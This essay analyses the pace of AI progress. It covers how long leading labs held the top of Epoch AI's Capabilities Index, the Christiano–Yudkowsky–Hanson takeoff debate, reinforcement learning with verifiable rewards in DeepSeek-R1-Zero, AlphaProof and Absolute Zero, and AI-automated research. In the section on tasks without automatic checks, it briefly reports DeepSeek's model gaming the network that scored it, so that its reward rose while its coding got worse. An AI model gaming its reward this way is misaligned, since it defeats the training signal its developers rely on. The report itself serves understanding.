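Individual benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, are poor for measuring long trends because the best models get nearly everything right within one to three years. Epoch AI therefore combines them in its Capabilities Index, which now draws on more than 50 benchmarks. Results from models tested on both an old benchmark and a harder new one link the two, so that models from different years fit on one scale. The unit is arbitrary, set by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) 150.

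GPT-4 held the top position for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the lead by June 2026, and Epoch AI calculates that they held it for a median of about seven weeks. These are the longest leads:

| Model | Company | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 98 |
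| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 58 |

The seven-week figure makes the competition look more even than it was, because it counts models, and a company's new model can replace its own earlier one. OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini, for example, so the company led for 194 days in a row, until March 2025. On Epoch AI's scores, it led again for about seven months, from April to November 2025, with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. The lead has passed between laboratories 12 times since March 2023, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data.

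Seven months is still less than half of DeepMind's 16-month lead over any public Go program of superhuman strength, and OpenAI's margin was often small. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, Grok 4 scored 147.4, compared with 148.8 for OpenAI's o3-pro. At the pace of recent years, that difference is about a month's progress.

Some of the changes at the top may not be real. GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 with 150.5 points to 150.0, although the plausible range for its score ran from 147 to 157. Epoch AI counts any increase, and notes that several leads would last moderately longer if it required a statistically significant one. It also recalculates old scores when it adds tests, so its ranking of past models depends partly on tests added later. Correcting for these problems would not show one laboratory far ahead since 2024, but the exact count of 17 is not reliable.

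GPT-4 comes closest to the pattern in Go. OpenAI's rivals needed almost a year to match it, and Claude 3 Opus then beat it by less than a point. But GPT-4 does not appear to have been a large jump. It scored about 126, seven points above OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from a year earlier, and that gain was close to the average rate of improvement at the time. The early scores are very uncertain, and GPT-4's could be anywhere from 115 to 133. A laboratory can apparently lead for a long time without a sudden jump if its rivals are slow to catch up.

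### How far behind the others are

A second way to measure a lead is by how soon a comparable system becomes available to everybody. Open-weight models suit this measure because anyone can download their trained weights and run them. For every day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months.

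This method favors the open-weight models, since it counts them as having caught up when they may still be slightly behind. If the open-weight model's best estimate has to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. The average gap of 8 points also suggests the longer figure, because the leading models have recently gained 14 points a year, which makes 8 points about seven months of progress.

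The true lag may be even longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. The index also leaves out models without enough public results, and leading companies don't always release their best models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in computer security, where secrecy is especially likely, at six to seven months.

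The lag may also have grown a little. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Continued growth would matter to anyone worried about a single runaway laboratory, but one month is small compared with the uncertainty about the method.

The lag is similar to the time Facebook needed to copy AlphaGo Zero, even though leading language model companies publish much less about how they train their models. That fits Christiano's expectation for a crowded industry, where many groups have the expertise and money to find the same improvements.

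Only a few developers make the most capable models, however. According to Epoch AI, American developers have made every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The evidence therefore suggests that no single laboratory has left all the others behind, but it does not show that many laboratories can build the best models.

### The change of pace in 2024

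In principle, the lead could change rapidly because companies were taking turns making large jumps. The index shows one clear change of pace, in April 2024, when Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best score rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. Data from METR, a research group that measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, show a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024.

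Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and with a growing use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Models without this kind of reasoning gained only 6 points a year.

Some of the acceleration may be a recovery from an unusually slow year. In the scores that Epoch AI published with its estimate, the best model had 109 points in December 2021, GPT-4 had 126 in March 2023, and the best model in April 2024 had 127. The top score rose by over 13 points a year until GPT-4's release, not far below the pace after April 2024. It then barely changed for a year, which lowered the average for the whole slow period to about 8 points a year. This explanation is tentative because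 Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

The first reasoning models were also the closest thing to a jump in these figures, and their lead can be measured in the same way as AlphaGo's. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 points, compared with 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12 weeks earlier, and o1 reached 142.7 three months later. At the trend of 8 points a year, the total gain of 12.7 points would have taken 19 months. It took about six, so OpenAI was 13 months ahead of the trend.

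By the same calculation, AlphaGo Zero was nearly 14 years ahead of the trend in Go, before any corrections. The comparison depends on treating index points as equal steps, which is as debatable as treating Elo points that way. Still, the difference is so large that a different scale probably would not reverse it.

OpenAI's rivals also caught up quickly. In January 2025, a little over four months after o1-mini appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that scored higher. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 in March. Reasoning models count partly against Christiano, because one idea improved performance far more than a modest increase in model size would have. But they support his larger claim that in a heavily funded field a good idea does not stay with one company for long.

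### What a steady trend leaves open

The index rises smoothly partly because it averages many abilities. Hanson had made the same point about economies. A company could make a dangerous advance in one area while its overall score stayed on trend.

Software security may offer an example of such a jump. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws without human help, and it gave selected partners access before any public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. The timing suggests that AI found many of them, but other models were also improving, and some organisations may have searched harder after the announcement. The table behind Epoch AI's ranking of leaders lists an early version of Mythos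 without a score.

The trend is steady but also fast. At 14 points a year, the best models cover the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the index in about 21 months. Tegmark expected steady progress until AI could design AI, so the index is consistent with his view.

Steady progress can feel sudden too, as Scott Alexander illustrates in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Suppose an AI's intelligence triples every year, but people can measure it only indirectly. In the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about a slightly better test result. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Someone who later found the right measure would see the same rate of progress in both years.

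Christiano predicts that world output, which currently takes about 25 years to double, will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Neither doubling has happened, so the benchmark data have not tested his central forecast. He also put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, which makes him much less certain than people who cite him as the defender of gradual progress might suggest.

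Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to pinpointing their disagreement when they discussed how long an AI would need to foom without human help. Both agreed that an AI able to do it in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours, and Christiano thought it would come years before. He imagined a graph of the time required, falling by perhaps half each year. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who took part in the discussion, suggested that the two men differed about where the graph begins. No amount of time would be enough for GPT-3, which would produce web pages forever if left to itself. Christiano expected the first AI that could foom at all to need a long time, whereas Yudkowsky expected it to need quite a short one.

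No benchmark yet measures this time, so a smooth index is only indirect evidence about it. Christiano agreed that if AI improved AI the way AlphaZero improved at Go, the improvement would be extremely fast. He doubted that AI would improve this way, because he thought people would build AI that is mediocre at improving itself before they build AI that is great at it.

Yudkowsky's favourite precedent for a late leap was human evolution. Animals with brains had existed for hundreds of millions of years before one line of apes developed, in about seven million years, into a species that builds cities and spacecraft. Alexander calculates that seven million years is roughly the same share of the history of animals as one year is of the history of AI research.

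Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities could remain unused for a long time. AI companies do want useful systems and constantly look for easy improvements. Alexander compared evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years before remembering to open a sales department. He found Christiano's reply convincing enough to give the chimpanzee analogy little weight. The reply is good as long as companies know which abilities to look for. If an important ability does not show up in their tests or revenue, they could leave easy improvements in it unused, as happened in evolution.

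### How the writers have changed their minds

In late 2021, Yudkowsky looked back at his debate with Hanson and wrote that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own had been. He had been unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity a system needed before it began to generalise, and by how fast such systems improved with more compute. In 2008 he had thought that rapid gains would require recursive self-improvement, but he now thought that engineers could scale a system up to human level or somewhat beyond without it.

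This made his forecast less abrupt in one respect. He wrote that if large gains can come before any foom begins, it is more plausible that AI will remain for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence, though he was not sure that this would help anyone.

In a written exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, Yudkowsky separated the two processes more clearly. In the first, which they called the slide, people make AI more capable by adding compute and training. Yudkowsky said his theory did not strongly constrain how fast this would happen. The second, the fall, begins when the slide reaches an edge beyond which the AI can improve itself all the way to superintelligence. He was confident that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would be over the edge. He was less sure about anything lower, though he thought the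 edge might lie below human level.

A slide is compatible with the index's steady rise since then, but it would be compatible with almost any other speed too. Yudkowsky also judges himself rather generously in his reassessment. Simple designs did go much further than Hanson had expected. But they did so by learning from an enormous amount of human text, and several companies reached similar levels within months of one another. Both facts fit Hanson's side of the 2008 debate better than Yudkowsky's.

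Hanson changed his mind less. In his March 2023 blog post *AI Risk, Again*, a response to the alarm over ChatGPT, he still thought it unlikely that one system would suddenly improve itself far beyond all others without its owners noticing.

Tegmark later put less emphasis on the lone, secretive team of *Life 3.0* and more on competition between companies. In a March 2023 open letter, his Future of Life Institute described AI laboratories as locked in an "out-of-control race" and asked all of them to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

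## Has reinforcement learning given language models gains like AlphaGo Zero's?

Reasoning models, which arrived as progress in language models sped up in 2024, get much of their skill from training that resembles AlphaGo Zero's. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this method doesn't need the human feedback that earlier reinforcement learning for chatbots required. The model can learn to reason without being shown how, much as AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go.

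### How the training works

DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero on its way to building R1. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *DeepSeek-R1*. Each round has four steps:

1. The model receives a question, such as a competition maths problem with a known answer or a programming task with a set of tests.
2. It writes 16 separate answers, reasoning at length before each final result.
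3. A simple program gives an answer 1 point if the result is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. (The model also earns a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places.)
4. The training procedure compares each answer with the rest of the group. It makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so.

The size of each adjustment depends on the answer's advantage:

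advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, counting only the points for correctness. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that question. A model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before it can learn to solve it reliably.

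The automatic check serves the same purpose as the result of a finished game in AlphaGo Zero's training. But R1-Zero has no opponent, so people have to supply its problems, which don't get harder as it improves. It also has no tree search. AlphaGo Zero's search provided better move probabilities at every position, whereas R1-Zero gets one score for an answer that may run to thousands of tokens, and that score doesn't show which steps were good.

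DeepSeek tried tree search, inspired by AlphaGo. The team split answers into smaller parts and searched through possible continuations, but language allows far more of these than a board game does. Limiting the number of branches left the model stuck on mediocre solutions. The team also struggled to train a value network that could judge a half-finished answer. Guo and colleagues say they couldn't get the model to keep improving through search, but they don't think this proves that search can't work.

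### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero gained

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised it to 86.7%. The run used 512 GPUs for 198 hours, just over eight days, and renting them would cost about $200,000. The model wrote 512 answers for each of 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million in total, close to the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run.

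Memorised answers probably don't explain the improvement, because R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese olympiad held after collection of the model's pretraining data ended.

Scores and answer lengths made one clear jump during training, at update 8,200, when the engineers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. Guo and colleagues also describe an "aha moment", when the model suddenly began to write "wait" much more often while rechecking its work. Its use of "wait" rose most sharply after about update 8,000, so the longer limit may have contributed. Overall, words that signal second thoughts became five to seven times as common, but gradually.

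Competitive programming allows a closer comparison with Go, because the website Codeforces rates its contestants on a scale similar to Elo. Guo and colleagues give these ratings for several models. The o1 figure comes from official reports, and they estimated the others themselves:

| Model | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 759 |
| DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chatbot | 1,134 |
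| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 1,444 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 1,820 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2,029 |
| OpenAI o1 | 2,061 |

DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same pretrained model, so most of the 895 points between them must come from the later training. OpenAI gained 1,061 points in the four months between GPT-4o and o1-mini, while DeepMind gained 1,119 in the ten months between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master. Language models therefore made a jump in this one skill about as large as the biggest in Go, although the two scales are not strictly comparable. Averaged over many skills, the same OpenAI models were only about 13 months ahead of the trend.

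### Where the knowledge came from

"Zero" in R1-Zero's name means that DeepSeek gave it no worked examples of reasoning before the reinforcement learning. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it did not start from random behaviour, because its base model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and books, including a lot of mathematics and code. Some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have learned from those indirectly. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 operations, 20 times AlphaGo Zero's total.

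The quality of this starting point mattered a lot. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried the method on two smaller models, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers grew longer but became repetitive. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics did improve, scoring 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for a version trained in the ordinary way. Its developer released the base model before OpenAI's first reasoning models came out, so it could not have been trained on their outputs. Reinforcement learning seems to need a base model that already produces some good solutions, and pretraining on enough relevant material can partly make up for small size.

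### AlphaProof: a checker for every step

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1-Zero's training because a program can't easily tell whether a proof in ordinary language is correct. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof avoids the problem by writing its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes AlphaProof.

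AlphaProof is closer to AlphaZero than R1-Zero is, since it searches a tree of possible proof steps and learns from the proofs that succeed. But it too depends on pretraining. Google DeepMind (2024) described it as combining a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's algorithm. Its training problems also came from people. According to DAIR.AI's summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, a system based on Google's Gemini model turned about a million problems in ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. Many of these must be variants or faulty translations, but they are still useful for practice because Lean can check a proof of any statement.

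At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, bringing the combined score to silver-medal level. Science Media Centre Spain reports in *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) that the result took several days of computation, while contestants have nine hours. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge limits on other kinds of difficult problem, according to Nature Asia (2025).

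Like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaProof used search and had a perfectly reliable way to check its results, but it still scored below the best teenagers at the mathematical olympiad. One reason may be that a Go program needs to learn only one game, while each olympiad problem can require a new idea.

### Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the lack of an opponent by having one language model both invent programming puzzles and solve them. Each puzzle involves a short program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out whichever of the three is missing. Running the program shows whether the puzzle works and whether the solution is right, so nobody has to write an answer key.

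The solver's reward is 1 or 0, as before. The inventor's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds over several attempts:

reward = 1 − success rate, or 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails

The inventor gets a reward of 0.75 if the solver gets a puzzle right in 2 of 8 attempts, and 0.125 if it gets 7 right. The formula gives the most to puzzles the solver can barely solve, though Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. As the solver improves, old puzzles become less rewarding, and the inventor has to come up with harder ones. AlphaGo Zero got the same effect by playing against itself.

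A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on its own puzzles gained 10.9 points on maths tests, and a version that specialised in code gained 15.2. Coding models trained on problems that people had collected gained an average of 0.65 points in maths. Across maths and coding, Zhao and colleagues' program beat the best earlier models trained without worked examples by 1.8 points. Gains were greater for larger models, rising from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion.

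These improvements are useful but much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's. The "zero" applies only to the last stage of training, because all of these models had learned from human text before they started generating puzzles.

| | AlphaGo Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | AlphaProof | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | random network | pretrained model | pretrained model | pretrained model |
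| Judge of success | rules of Go | answer key or software tests | Lean | running the program |
| Source of challenge | itself | problems from people | translated problems from people | itself |
| Tree search | yes | no | yes | no |

### Does the training add abilities?

If pretraining supplies so much, reinforcement learning may only teach a model to use abilities that it already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. A model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt will succeed at least once in k attempts with probability

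1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. An invented example with two problems shows how training could raise a model's ordinary score while reducing the range of problems it can solve.

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average score, 1 attempt | Average score, 256 attempts |
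|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images, using models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually solved more. On 30 AIME problems, one base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not solved.

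Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' maths scores, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For most of those problems, the base models had produced at least one sound solution. The base models would also have been fairly likely to write the solutions that the trained models gave.

In a separate experiment, they followed one model through training:

| Updates | Practice problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
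|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After the first 150 updates, the model kept getting much better at the problems it practised on, but little of this improvement carried over to new ones.

Yue and colleagues attribute the contrast with Go to the larger number of choices a language model faces. A random Go player still finishes games and wins some of them, but a model writing random tokens would practically never produce a correct proof or program, so it needs pretraining to get any reward. Pretraining then limits what it tries, because answers that depart far from familiar patterns are mostly nonsense and reinforcement learning discourages them. AlphaGo Zero also had tree search, which could find good moves that its network had rated as unlikely. Most language models trained with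 reinforcement learning learn only from answers they already tend to write.

The best objection is that finding the right answer once in 256 attempts shouldn't count as an ability, since it is little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. Making a model succeed every time may be worth more than enabling it to solve a few more problems. Yue and colleagues accept that random typing would also solve every problem eventually, but reply that a few hundred attempts is a realistic number. That is reasonable for programs, which software can test, but less so for most other work.

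Their training experiments were also short, at 450 updates compared with R1-Zero's 10,400, and they left open whether much longer training would take a model past its base. Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 helped a little. They also found that a model could exceed its base by learning from a stronger model's worked solutions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes their conclusion, claiming that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if the training problems follow a planned sequence, or curriculum. The 2025 results are therefore good evidence about that year's common methods, but not about a permanent limit.

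### Tasks without an automatic check

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from the results of its own actions. They write that the knowledge AI can gain from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*). Sutton had argued in 2019 that the biggest advances came from methods that used a lot of computing and little built-in human knowledge (described in The Decoder, *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*).

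Silver and Sutton propose to get around the shortage of automatic checks by taking rewards from measurements of the world. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, for example, and a teaching program from exam results. This would greatly widen the range of tasks AI could learn, but learning would be much slower than in self-play. AlphaGo Zero finished 19 games a second, while a sleep programme takes weeks to show a result. Silver and Sutton suggest that the time needed for real-world trials could slow AI that improves itself. Their forecast thus supports the idea that AI will learn more widely without human examples, but only weakly supports the idea of sudden jumps.

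DeepSeek's experience shows how hard the extension is. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same answer and wrote poorly. It scored 24.7% on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, while the ordinary chatbot V3 scored 70.0%. To build R1, DeepSeek added about 800,000 training examples, including some on writing and translation, and used another neural network to score answers for helpfulness. This raised the AlpacaEval score to 87.6%. Part of that gain may come from learning to write answers that neural networks score highly, because AlpacaEval also uses a language model as its judge.

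A Go program can raise its score only by winning, but DeepSeek's model soon learned to exploit the network that scored its answers. In one run, its reward kept rising while it got worse at programming. DeepSeek therefore used rewards from such networks only for the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the final stage.

Other researchers have looked for substitutes for automatic checking. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) notes that the first imitations of R1-Zero all concentrated on maths and code, and proposes a method for subjects where no program can check the answer. It trains the model to give a higher probability to a reference answer, which someone still has to supply. *Writing-Zero* (2025) tries to apply similar reinforcement learning to writing. In its October 2026 version, *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes this kind of reinforcement learning as a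 method for tasks with verifiable outcomes and credits much of its success to that focus.

### Two fast rises in 2026

By 2026, some test scores were rising about as abruptly as Go ratings had. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules and goal the player has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

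The September figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and sends the model's moves back. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. Better software around the model therefore added 37 points without further training, much as search added more than 2,100 rating points to AlphaGo Zero's network. The scores can't show how much of the earlier rise came from reinforcement learning, or from practice on similar games.

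FrontierMath Tier 4 contains the hardest problems in Epoch AI's collection of advanced mathematics problems. The best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, achieved by GPT-6 Astra. Between those dates, Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the collection's problems, corrected the collection, and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The corrections explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the July 2025 score would have been only about 9% on the remaining problems.

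If each problem is treated as an opponent of equal strength, a rise from 9% to 97.6% equals about 1,050 Elo points in 14 months, close to DeepMind's gain in Go between AlphaGo Lee and Master. The problems are not equally hard, so this is only a rough indication of scale. A program can check FrontierMath answers, which makes the benchmark well suited to training on verifiable rewards. But the models also changed in other ways over those 14 months, and the score alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

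Both rises are large, but neither test has a long record to compare them with. Grace could calculate a normal year's progress in Go from three decades of ratings, while ARC-AGI-3 was six months old. Steady improvement can also produce a steep rise on a test where scores start near zero and stop at 100%, especially if the problems are of similar difficulty. Two companies also shared the rise on ARC-AGI-3. On Epoch AI's broader Capabilities Index, GPT-6 Astra scored 167, which was 17 points more than GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. At the trend of 14 points a year, the gain would have been about 15. The model that set both records was therefore close to the trend in overall ability, so the resemblance to Go is mostly limited to particular skills.

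### AI research done by AI

A jump in general ability could still come from AI that speeds up AI research. None of the training described so far does this, because engineers chose the method and the network, as they did for AlphaGo Zero. But AI research involves a lot of programming, the kind of skill that verifiable rewards have improved most.

Anthropic looked for such an effect in its own work and reported no sustained doubling of its pace in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5. That month it also estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, although it used its own models to make the ratings.

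A simple calculation suggests that the two findings fit together. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

A share of 26% gives a speedup of about 1.35 times, while a doubling would need a share of 50%. This is only a rough guide, since Claude may also speed up work that people lead, and its own work still takes time. Under the formula, AI's share of the work could grow by the same amount every month and still produce a sharp acceleration near the end, because going from 0% to 10% makes research 11% faster, while going from 80% to 90% doubles its pace.

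Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) judge that the feedback loops have so far been too weak to produce such a jump, but are getting stronger. How far they can go depends on the work that AI can't speed up. A laboratory that automated all its programming would still have to wait for training runs to finish, and someone would still have to decide which results were worth pursuing, a judgement that has no automatic check.
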